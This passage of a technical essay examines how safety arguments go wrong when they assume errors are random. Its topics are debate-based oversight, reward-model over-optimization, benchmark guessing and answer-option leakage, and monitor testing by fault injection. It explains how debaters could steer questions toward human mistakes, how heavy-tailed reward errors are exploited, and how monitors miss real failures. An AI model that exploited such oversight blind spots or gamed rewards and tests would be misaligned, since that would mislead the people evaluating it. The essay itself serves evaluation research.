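Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, suggests a partial remedy in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He replaces the assumption that human errors are random with the weaker assumption that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may rewrite the human answers to any questions he chooses, in any way he likes, as long as they make up no more than ε of all questions.

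If Alice's case for a false claim depends on human mistakes, Bob can include those mistakes in his set and correct them. With unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument survives every set Bob could choose. Writing out the whole set would be impractical, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob that decides, question by question, whether to reject the human answer. Random sampling would check that the copy doesn't reject too many answers.

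It is hard to decide which set of questions ε should be a fraction of. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally encounter, and a debate ends by asking a person 50 questions. If those were an ordinary mix, the person would probably get at most one wrong. But the debaters influence which questions come up, and they might draw all 50 from the 1% that people get wrong. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer enough of them correctly.

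Commenters raised two further objections. First, developers can't measure ε on questions whose answers nobody knows. One reply was to give teams of experts more time to produce more accurate answers. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, but this sets ε based on usefulness rather than safety. Second, very few human answers may be relevant to a particular question, so Bob could rewrite all of them without exceeding his limit. Alice might then lose even when she is right.

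*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends the concern to AI systems that do safety research. It argues that optimization will concentrate their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Shared weights and training data may also make the systems' outputs more correlated than the work of different people. The paper adds that debate and similar methods may not work because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

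### Selecting for high reward

Developers often train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an output, then train a language model to produce outputs that score well. The score is U = V + X, where V is the output's true quality and X is the reward model's error. Even if X averages zero and is independent of V, choosing high-scoring outputs favors those with a high X.

For instance, suppose each output's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among 1,000 outputs will average about 4.6, but on average half of that is error. The chosen output's true quality therefore averages about 2.3, compared with 3.2 for the best of the 1,000. Although error and quality are independent before selection, a larger error means lower quality among outputs with the same high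 score.

Selection still helped in this example because extreme errors were very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the benefit of selection depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If errors are independent of quality and have a light enough tail, choosing higher and higher scores keeps raising quality, provided quality has no upper limit. If errors have a heavy tail and quality has a much lighter one, the average quality of the chosen outputs falls back to what it was without selection, because nearly all of the highest scores come from very large errors.

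Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its original behavior. They measure the change with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over the outputs x,

where Q and P are the output probabilities before and after training. The training objective subtracts a multiple of this number from the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can gain as much average reward as it likes while keeping the KL divergence as small as it likes.

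For example, suppose training makes rewards above some level t occur with probability 10/t, which raises the average reward by at least 10. The original chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ if the tail is heavy and e⁻ᵗ if it is light.

| Level t | Chance of a higher reward after training | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

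In the heavy-tailed case, the model can obtain the extra reward with almost no KL penalty by very occasionally producing an output with a huge score. If those scores are due to error, quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily find such a solution, but the KL penalty doesn't rule it out.

Two old open reward models appeared to have light tails. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. A developer can also prevent heavy tails by capping the reward, but when large values are real, the cap removes real differences between them. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

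Light-tailed errors guarantee good results only if they are also independent of quality. Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that optimizing too hard for a reward model's score eventually lowers true quality. This wouldn't happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which selecting for high scores fails even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Quality again has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes random errors on outputs with quality between −1 and 1, and none on better or worse ones. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary outputs with large errors, because exceptional outputs are much rarer. They state that average quality tends to 0 as the required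 score rises. The limit is 1, because among ordinary outputs the better ones need a slightly smaller error to qualify. Either way, average quality stops improving as the required score keeps rising.

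## Evaluations that assume guesses are random

Developers also use test scores in safety arguments. If a model gets about 25% on four-option questions about dangerous biology, they may conclude that it lacks the knowledge, because random guessing would do as well. They may also conclude that a model can do a math problem if it gives the right 20-digit answer, because nobody could guess such a number. Both conclusions depend on how well a guesser would score, which people usually calculate by assuming that a guesser is equally likely to pick any possible answer.

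### The most a guesser can score

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, derive the limit on guessing for a very simple test. They showed 205 models rows of identical items and asked for the exact number. Suppose a model has lost count but knows roughly how long the row is, and gives each answer x with probability Q(x). If the true count is L, then

chance of a right guess = Q(L) ≤ the largest Q(x).

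If the model guesses evenly among 20 counts, the limit is 1 in 20. If it puts half its probability on one of the 20, the limit is 1 in 2.

To get credit for counting up to some length, a model has to be right on more than half of the rows up to that point. If each guess is right with probability at most q (below one half) and the guesses are independent, the chance of managing this over k rows by luck is at most

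(2√(q(1 − q)))ᵏ.

A model that guesses evenly among four counts has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a score of 49 rows. The median score was 50, so luck is a poor explanation for a typical score.

The bound holds only if errors are independent, and the wrong counts weren't. Past the point where Gemini 3.7 Flash lost count, 32 of its 47 errors were exactly 100 too low. Those answers were still marked wrong, but a model that picked one of four offsets at random, one of them zero, and applied it to every row would pass the whole test one time in four, however many rows there were.

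Wrong counts also gathered on round numbers. A model that answers 100 whenever it loses count is right for only one row on this test, but it would do much better on a test where 100 was a common answer. Let K(a) be the share of questions whose right answer is a. A guesser who ignores the questions scores on average

Σ K(a) Q(a), summed over the answers a.

This is at most the largest K(a), which the guesser reaches by always giving the most common answer. This maximum equals one divided by the number of answers only if every answer is equally common.

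### Questions answerable from the options

In multiple-choice tests, the order and length of the options can help a guesser too. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal court judges. Option A was right for 28.9% of them, so always choosing A scores higher than the 25% expected from random guessing. Always choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%.

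Ovcharov then showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, eight times in random orders. Haiku was right 38.3% of the time. It chose correctly all eight times on 1,419 questions, whereas random guessing would do so on an average of 0.2. Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku got right at least five times and tested other models on the 8,128 that remained, again showing only the options.

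| Model | Score without the question | Score expected from position habits alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92% of the time, which explains nearly all of its advantage over the 25% expected from random guessing. The position of the options doesn't explain GPT-5.6's score. The questions had been filtered using only Haiku, which left plenty of information that a stronger model could use. Haiku scored below chance because the filter kept the questions on which it tended to prefer a wrong option.

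Some of this success requires real knowledge. One question has the options "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions", and only the first matches the wording of the Civil Code. A model that knows the code can reject the second without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and answer that question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both strategies in models' written reasoning.

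Cruder clues, such as the length of an option, also affect models' answers. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a small Qwen model that processes images scored 93.4% on one test when the right option was longer than the others and 64.9% when the lengths matched. Telling the model to eliminate three options instead of choosing one lowered both scores by about 12 points without narrowing the gap.

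*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a model to answer from the options alone, without seeing the question or any image. The model scored 34% on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%, and 51% on MMMU Pro, a ten-option test about images. These scores show how much information about the answers the options contain, though a model without this training may not use all of it.

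### What changing the options corrects

Evaluators usually correct for a model's preference for certain answer positions by asking each question several times with the right answer in different places. If a model chose by position alone, its accuracy with the right answer at A would be the rate at which it picks A, and likewise for B, C and D. Those four rates add up to 100%, so its average accuracy across the four positions would be 25%, however strongly it favored one of them.

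Ovcharov tried this on 400 of the filtered questions, still hiding the question text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. Its average was 35.7%, so it was also using the options' wording. GPT-5.6 scored about 50% in every position. Moving the options around removes the effect of position but leaves clues in their wording.

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, propose a stricter test. They shuffle the options, delete some, or replace wrong ones with "none of the above", and check whether the model is right every time. They argue that full consistency rules out random guessing. If a model's guesses were independent and each had a 25% chance of being right, it would get ten versions right only about once in a million tries. But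 the guesses of a model that always picks the longest option aren't independent. The right option appears in every version, so if it is the longest, the model will nearly always be right.

A model can pick the right answer in every option order without seeing the question. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a small Gemma model answered 172 questions from a biology test correctly in all 24 possible option orders. It also got 39 of them (23%) right in all 24 orders when the question was hidden.

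Rewriting the wrong options can overcorrect. Ovcharov replaced them with right answers to other questions, so that every option stated real law. When Sonnet saw only the options, its score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. With the question, it fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. Avoiding Sonnet's options-only choice and guessing evenly among the other three would score just 27.7%, although Ovcharov calls the rewritten set as exploitable as the original because someone could invert the model's choices. A bigger problem is that we can no longer assume a model with no knowledge would score 25%.

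The format of LEXam, a set of questions from Swiss law exams, avoided these problems from the start. Its options are references such as "i and iii" to statements listed in the question. Without the question, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8%.

### Remembering the test

A model may also answer correctly without seeing the question because it has memorized the test. The Ukrainian exam has been public since July 2024, so Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each of 406 questions and asked models to reproduce it. The examiners invented those options, so a model can't work out their wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% almost word for word and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, which suggests some exposure to the exam.

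If recall explained the high scores, the models should have done better on the questions whose wrong options they could reproduce. Instead, Gemini scored 3 points lower on those questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 5 points lower. The intervals still allow an advantage of up to 14 points, so the result counts against recall as the main explanation but doesn't rule it out. Ovcharov also tested GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly ended before the exam came out. It gained almost nothing from the options, but this may be because it is a weaker model, not because it hadn't seen the exam.

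In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed three models only the answer options from the biology test WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 54.7%, although its training data reportedly ended before the test's release. A model can therefore score far above the 25% expected from random guessing without having seen the question or the test.

### Chance scores and missing knowledge

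WMDP-Bio measures knowledge of biology that could be relevant to weapons, and developers use it to check whether they have kept such knowledge out of a model. To see how guessing affects that check, suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest correctly with probability g. Its score is k + (1 − k)g, so

k = (score − g) / (1 − g).

| Score | Success rate when guessing, g | Share of answers known, k |
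|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 25% | 16.8% | 10% |
| 46% | 25% | 28% |
| 46% | 46% | 0% |

A model that scores exactly 25% might therefore know a tenth of the answers, if the wrong options mislead it as much as Ovcharov's rewritten ones misled Sonnet. Knowing that much could matter on a dangerous subject. A score can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, so a model could get that score without knowing any biology.

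They trained several models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text on these subjects. To reduce guessing, they dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions (31.8%) that three models had all answered correctly after seeing only the answer options. If the models' successes had been independent, all three would have answered only about 14% of the questions correctly.

On the remaining 868 questions, one filtered model scored 33.9%, compared with 43.2% for the unfiltered one. A 25% baseline for random guessing is probably too low here, because the published totals imply that the three option-only models scored 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the same questions. Measured against 25%, the filtered model seems to know about 12% of the answers, but it may have known none of them and used clues in the answer options. It was much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, though, and perhaps less able to use such clues.

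O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version without a list of options. They put each possible answer after the question separately and counted the one with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's answer. The filtered models scored at chance, which is better evidence of ignorance than the multiple-choice result. But this test only measures recall. The filtered models did well on a similar test when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a chance score is little evidence of how a model that can search the web would do.

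Guessing can also distort tests of whether an attacker can restore knowledge removed from a model. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions. An attack raised accuracy on 21 of them, and the right option was the longest in 11 of those 21, compared with 1 of the other 7. The sample is tiny, but some of what looks like recovered knowledge may be better guessing.

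### Answers that are hard to guess

Test writers can drop multiple-choice options and ask questions whose answers could take a huge number of values. FrontierMath, a math benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI, requires a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, according to a contributor's account in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). A program can then grade hundreds of problems without anyone checking a proof.

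Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) describe 100 research-level questions with a different rule in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*. They asked contributors for "unguessable" answers, meaning that a reader who worked out no details would have no realistic chance of being right, even with several guesses.

The Leipzig rule is closer to Dai and Fan's limit, because it concerns how likely someone is to guess the right answer, not how many digits the answer has. Suppose the answer to a problem about arrangements is 21!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 21, which has 20 digits. If the problem suggests only ten standard formulas, one of them correct, a model that picks one at random will be right 10% of the time, even though there are 9 × 10¹⁹ 20-digit numbers. The Leipzig rule was harder to meet in practice. Stump and colleagues acknowledge that several questions had so few possible answers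 that someone could guess the right one rather easily.

Repeated attempts make guessing more effective. Claude Opus 4.7 had 20 attempts at each of the 100 Leipzig questions and got 44 right at least once, but only 15% of its attempts were correct. On 19 of those 44, it succeeded in three attempts or fewer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, so a single success is weak evidence of skill when there are about ten plausible answers. A hard derivation that usually goes wrong would produce the same low success rates, so we can't use the totals to distinguish it from guessing.

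Other Leipzig results are hard to attribute to luck. Contributors changed three of their own answers to match GPT-5.5 Pro's, and the model is unlikely to have memorized those answers, since the contributors themselves had got the questions wrong. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly with one attempt at each, using web search and code. Guessing could produce that score only if nearly all the questions were easy to guess.

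A right answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was valid. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue that scoring only the final answer gives credit for faulty reasoning, and they test models on proofs that a program can check. They note that o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME competition. It scored 6% on one of their proof-writing tasks, compared with 22% for o3. Some of its competition answers may have come from shortcuts, but writing formal proofs is also a separate skill, so the gap doesn't measure how often this happened. A developer who wants a model to check safety proofs needs evidence of how it performs on proofs, even if its final-answer scores are near perfect.

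### Rewards for lucky answers

Guesses can affect training as well as testing. Developers often train models on math problems by rewarding right final answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and a program marks each answer. If n₊ attempts are right and n₋ are wrong, the weights that the attempts get in training are

right answer: √(n₋/n₊),

wrong answer: −√(n₊/n₋).

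With 16 attempts, a right answer gets a weight of 3.87 if it is the only one, and 1 if it is one of eight. The larger weight makes sense if the rare right answer came from unusually good reasoning, but a lucky guess gets the same weight.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, estimated how easily the answers in a standard training set can be guessed. They sorted 7,399 math problems by the form of their answers and found that 24.41% had a whole-number answer from −10 to 10. There are 21 such numbers, so a uniformly random guess among them is right 4.76% of the time. In all, 56% of the problems had answers from a limited set.

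The answers aren't evenly spread, however. Always answering "2" is right on 2.69% of all the problems, which works out at about 11% of those with small whole-number answers. (Wang and colleagues also state that sampling evenly from the ten most common answers reaches 20.6%. That is the share of problems that the ten answers cover together. Picking one of the ten at random would be right only about 2.1% of the time.)

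The table shows what happens if a model can't solve any of the small-number problems and guesses instead. The numbers are illustrative, except for the share of problems whose answer is 2 (11%).

| How the model guesses | Right on average | Right when the answer is 2 | Groups of 16 with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the 21 numbers | 4.8% | 4.8% | 54% |
| "2" 30% of the time, otherwise evenly over the rest | 6.4% | 30% | 50% |
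| Always "2" | 11% | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, the average is only slightly higher than for even guessing, but many of the lucky guesses are on problems whose answer is 2. Suppose the model reached the right answer by reasoning in 5% of attempts and guessed in the rest. With even guessing, about half of its right answers would be lucky guesses. With the preference for 2, 85% of its right answers on problems whose answer is 2 would be lucky guesses.

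Training also penalizes the answer 2 on other problems whenever a different guess is right. For the model in the second row, the rewards for answering 2 outweigh the penalties by about three to two, so training would strengthen the habit. Once the model always answered 2, every group would be entirely right or entirely wrong, so all the weights would be zero and this kind of training could no longer correct the habit.

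Wang and colleagues propose giving every right answer the same weight, however rare it is, and scaling the weights of wrong answers to balance. For a model with half a billion parameters, this raised the average score on eight math tests from 34.2% to 36.6%, with some of the largest gains on multiple-choice tests. The score on MATH-500, which has open-ended questions, fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. The gains are uncertain because the researchers chose each run's best version by its average on the same eight tests. One of those gains, 6 points on SAT-Math, also seems to amount to four questions, since the published percentages fit a 64-question test.

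The results are consistent with GRPO overweighting lucky guesses, but Wang and colleagues didn't count how many rewards went to guesses. Their method still gives a lucky answer a positive weight, so a model that guesses can gain by favoring common answers.

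## Testing whether an argument depends on scattered errors

An evaluator can often tell from a safety argument alone whether it needs the system's errors to be scattered. If it does, the evaluator has to collect real errors and check how they are distributed. Artificial errors can help find mistakes that the safeguards miss, but they are a poor guide to how often the safeguards miss real ones.

### Finding the assumption on paper

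The assumption is easy to overlook in prose, so the evaluator should write the argument as a calculation. The invented shop's argument becomes

1,000,000 requests × 1% errors × 1/2,000 hits per error = 5 wrong-order actions a year.

The evaluator then marks each figure that comes from counting possible outputs, multiplying failure rates or treating votes as independent. The shop measured the 1%, but the 1/2,000 comes from counting possible numbers, so the evaluator marks the 1/2,000. If the shop adds a checker that misses 5% of wrong numbers, the evaluator marks the 5% too, unless somebody measured it on this assistant's mistakes.

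Next, the evaluator replaces each marked number with the worst value it could have.

| Marked step | Usual calculation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong identifier matches a real record | Valid set divided by output space | 1 |
| Two checks both miss a bad output | Product of the two miss rates | The lower of the two miss rates |
| Most of n voters are wrong, each with probability p (n odd) | Binomial formula | 2np/(n + 1) |

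The last entry comes from counting wrong votes. If n voters are each wrong with probability p, they cast an average of np wrong votes per question, and a wrong majority needs at least (n + 1)/2 of them. Three voters who are each wrong 5% of the time can produce a wrong majority on up to 7.5% of questions, worse than one voter alone. This happens if, whenever any voter is wrong, exactly two are. For the 13 agents that Patel and colleagues described, the worst case is 9.3%, compared with about one in a million if errors are independent.

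If the conclusion still holds after these replacements, it doesn't depend on scattered errors, and no measurement is needed. Suppose the shop's assistant can only cancel orders, and fixing a wrong cancellation costs $15. Even if all 10,000 wrong order numbers a year matched live orders, fixing the cancellations would cost $150,000, so a shop that can afford this doesn't need to measure how scattered the errors are.

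The worst case also has to be possible. For version 4 UUIDs, a hit rate of 1 is realistic only if the model could copy another record's UUID from its context.

If the conclusion fails, the calculation gives the hit rate the argument needs. A shop that can accept 100 wrong cancellations a year needs a hit rate below 1%, which is much easier to establish than a rate of 1 in 2,000.

### Collecting real errors

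The errors should come from the system as the developer will deploy it, with the same model, prompt, tools and kind of context, because small differences in the set-up can matter a great deal. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5% when Gurram showed it the format of each tool's arguments, so errors from the original set-up would have misrepresented those from the improved one.

The evaluator needs to know the correct output to recognize an error, so the shop could write test requests with known order numbers and run them against a copy of its live database. For each wrong number, it would record whether the order tool accepted it, which gives the hit rate, and whether the number had appeared in the context. Estimating the collision index and the largest single probability requires several errors on the same request, so the shop would also rerun some of the requests that produced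 wrong numbers.

Collecting even a small number of errors takes a lot of work when people have to find them by reading. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews with the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations. At that rate, collecting 6,000 would take about 350,000 reviews. A study of fabricated results in Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) needed at least 10 examples, but the 55 planned runs produced only 2.

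### How many errors are enough

Suppose none of n independent errors hits a live order. The hit rate h could still be above zero, because the evaluator may have been lucky. The usual 95% upper bound is the hit rate at which a run of n errors without a hit would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives h ≈ 3/n.

Supporting a claim that the hit rate is at most 1 in 2,000 therefore takes about 6,000 errors. If 1% of calls produce errors, the evaluator needs 600,000 calls to collect that many, which is more than seven months of the shop's traffic. Supporting a limit of 1% on the hit rate takes only 300 errors, or 30,000 calls.

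Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the sample contains no hits. If the true hit rate is exactly 1 in 2,000, a sample of 6,000 errors will contain three hits on average, and the system will fail the test about 95% of the time. A system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 would pass about 74% of the time. A single hit raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

An evaluator needs far fewer errors to refute an argument than to support it. If 30% of the assistant's wrong numbers belong to other customers, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first ten errors will be another customer's number. The evaluator should therefore examine a handful of errors before collecting thousands.

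The calls themselves may be affordable. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) puts the cost of 11,250 short responses at about $0.95, including a second model's evaluation of each. At that price, 600,000 responses would cost about $50. Testing an agent that reads long documents and uses several tools would cost far more.

Repeating the same request is a cheap way to get more errors, but those errors carry less information. The formula for a panel's effective votes applies here too. With m errors from each request and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the effective sample is

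n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose the shop collects 6,000 errors, 20 from each of 300 requests, and ρ is 0.4. The effective sample is about 700 errors, so finding no hits supports an upper bound of only about 1 in 230 on the hit rate. If all 20 errors from a request always have the same outcome, there are only 300 independent observations, and the bound rises to 1 in 100.

Broadwater's main tests used 90 prompts with 100 responses to each. If failures depend mostly on the prompt, an evaluator may learn little more about other prompts from those 9,000 responses than from 90. Broadwater warns that intervals based on independence may be too narrow, and calculates some of them by resampling whole prompts instead. Resampling doesn't help when there are no hits, because every new sample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) caution in *SSCBench* that such an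 interval describes only the cases tested. The simplest solution is to take one error from each of 6,000 different requests.

Evaluators may also be tempted to make errors more common, for example by choosing confusing requests. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks, calls such errors semi-natural. The model really makes them, but the sample contains too many of the kind that the test conditions provoke. Raising the temperature may not make errors more common. In Broadwater's tests, the failure rate of the open model GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

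An ordinary sample has the opposite weakness, since it may contain few or none of the rare errors. Suppose 999 in 1,000 wrong order numbers are typing slips that match nothing, and the other comes from an email thread about two orders and always hits. A random sample of 1,000 errors has a 37% chance of missing the second kind. If the developers later prevent 90% of the slips, the share of errors that hit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, although the number of wrong-order actions stays the same. Any situation that could plausibly produce a hit is therefore worth testing separately, even if it rarely comes up.

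### Injecting plausible wrong values

In fault injection, testers introduce errors on purpose and observe the effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives as reasons for this that some errors are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. To test for plausible errors, the shop could replace the correct order number with each of the following, just before the order tool receives it.

| Replacement | Example for the shop | Error it imitates |
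|---|---|---|
| Neighboring record | The next live order number | A wrong last digit |
| Value from the context | Another order in the same email thread | Copying the wrong number |
| Common default | The sample number in the tool's instructions | Filling in an unknown value |
| Obsolete name | The number of an order that the shop has since replaced | Relying on old information |
| Random value, for comparison | Eight random digits | A scattered error |

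If the safeguards stop 99.9% of the random numbers but only 20% of the neighboring ones, the test with random numbers provides almost no evidence about the errors that matter. The same sample-size rule applies to injected faults, so to support a claim that the miss rate for a given kind of fault is below 1%, the safeguards must stop all of 300 injected faults of that kind.

Several studies have found that plausible errors are harder to catch. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups ten times each on every kind of fault. They passed an average of 8.6 to 10 tests when a tool failed openly, depending on the fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned bad data.

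*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) asked a model to check wrong answers of varying plausibility to 1,929 questions. The paper used d′ to measure how well the model told right answers from wrong ones, where 0 means it couldn't tell them apart. The score was 5.08 when the wrong answer belonged to a different question, 3.07 when it was on topic but clearly wrong, 2.57 when it was plausible, and 1.78 when it was the model's own. Even a carefully chosen plausible value may therefore be easier to spot than a real mistake.

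A monitor's detection rate means little unless it is compared with its alarm rate on runs without a fault. Gurram's monitor, which watches for tool errors, raised an alarm in 3.2% of 374 runs with a well-formed wrong argument and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one, so it wasn't detecting the fault. Similarly, a format checker that He and colleagues tried flagged none of 120 runs with an injected fault.

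When an agent acts on an injected error, the tester also needs to know whether the agent had seen anything that contradicted the error. He et al. tested this with simulated airline bookings. In one test, the booking tool falsely reported that it had changed a reservation, and the agent could discover the error by looking up the reservation. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen the unchanged reservation in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57.

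In most of these failures, the agents hadn't looked at the evidence, so the failures don't show them ignoring it. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation before relying on it in all 29 of its runs, and the false report misled it once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never looked, and the report misled it in all 30. In another test, the altered record listed a return flight earlier than the outbound one. The agents could see both dates but used the wrong date in all 149 runs.

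The injected fault can also produce clues that reveal it. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) planted faults in databases and asked agents to find the cause. One fault renamed a column and triggered an error message that named it. GPT-5 identified the cause every time, but in 92% of cases it had looked at less than half of the relevant evidence. Without the detailed logs, GPT-5 mini's accuracy across several kinds of fault fell from 35% to 10%, in 20 runs of each version. A plausible wrong value usually triggers no error message, so a test with such clues would overstate how well the safeguards work.

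### Whether artificial errors represent real ones

Software engineers have studied this question through mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Each altered version is called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a set of tests detects. Engineers hope that tests that catch many mutants will also catch many real bugs.

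*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarizes a comparison in which carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of how well tests detected real faults, while hand-planted faults made the tests look worse than they were. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analyzed almost 15 million mutants and a set of past bug fixes, and concluded that mutants would have pointed developers to missing tests that could have prevented the bugs. But Papadakis and colleagues found that the link between mutation scores and detection of real bugs largely disappeared when they compared test sets of the same size.

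In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the comparison with about 101,000 tests written for Java code by 11 language models. Among tests from the same model, mutation scores predicted real-bug detection only weakly. Across models, the correlation was 0.86 when the researchers averaged the scores of each model's test sets and 0.62 when they combined the sets. Another version of the mutation score gave much weaker results across models. The score could therefore help a developer choose a model to write tests, but it is a poor guide to how many real bugs one set of tests will catch. The score also doesn't apply when the code already contains the bug, because mutation testing starts from tests that the code passes.

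Similarly, when researchers tested language models as safeguards in *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), errors they had inserted ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overstated how many real errors the models would find. The task was to mark the false parts of long image captions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07.

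Kwok and colleagues injected faults of different types from those in the real incidents they collected. Three models still ranked in the same order on both sets, but the comparison used only ten real incidents, and the rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

Making artificial errors more realistic doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to notice mistakes in their own reasoning. They studied the mistakes that models made in multiplication and wrote a program to imitate them. For Gemma 3 1B, the program could reproduce 99 of 100 real mistakes exactly. After training, the model noticed 83% of the artificial mistakes but only 20% of real ones. This is probably because real mistakes depend on context. A model may write a particular wrong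 digit specifically where the preceding text makes that digit likely, while the program put the same digit in places where it stood out.

Dubey's monitors, which had learned what normal agent runs look like, also did badly on real failures. They caught one of three fabrications and ranked failed runs as less suspicious than healthy ones more than half the time. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that most established hallucination detectors fell to near chance after the researchers removed the effects of how benchmarks were built, including the use of ready-made answers that the tested model hadn't written.

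Some evidence suggests that injected errors can be realistic. In *CORRECT* (2025), people shown a mixture of real and injected agent failures could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. *Aegis* (2025) found that its injected failures differed in meaning from real ones about as much as two collections of real failures differed from each other. But neither result shows whether a safeguard catches injected failures as often as real ones.

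A realistic appearance can even be a sign that simulated errors differ from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators rated a model's imitation bugs as more plausible than students' real bugs. The model mostly wrote textbook mistakes, whereas 28% of the students' bugs fit none of the named categories.

Artificial errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three models checking citations detected 89% to 98% of real-world fake citations, but only 66% to 73% of those that a model had made up for the test. An evaluator therefore can't treat the detection rate for artificial errors as an upper or lower limit on the rate for real ones.

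If a safeguard misses an injected error, that proves it can miss that value in that situation. But the best evidence for the detection rate comes from real errors that the evaluator has collected. Testers can rerun the safeguards on each one in its original context, which keeps whatever made the error look right. Even if there are too few real errors for a precise estimate, testers can check whether the injected errors were much easier to catch.

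### When to test again

These results apply only to the system that produced them. Dubey set up a monitor using runs of one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on the same tasks. The monitor performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.527, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After it was recalibrated on Llama, its AUROC rose to 0.885.

A small change to the prompt or the tools can matter as much. In the airline test, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to look up a reservation again after changing it. Agents then did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76.

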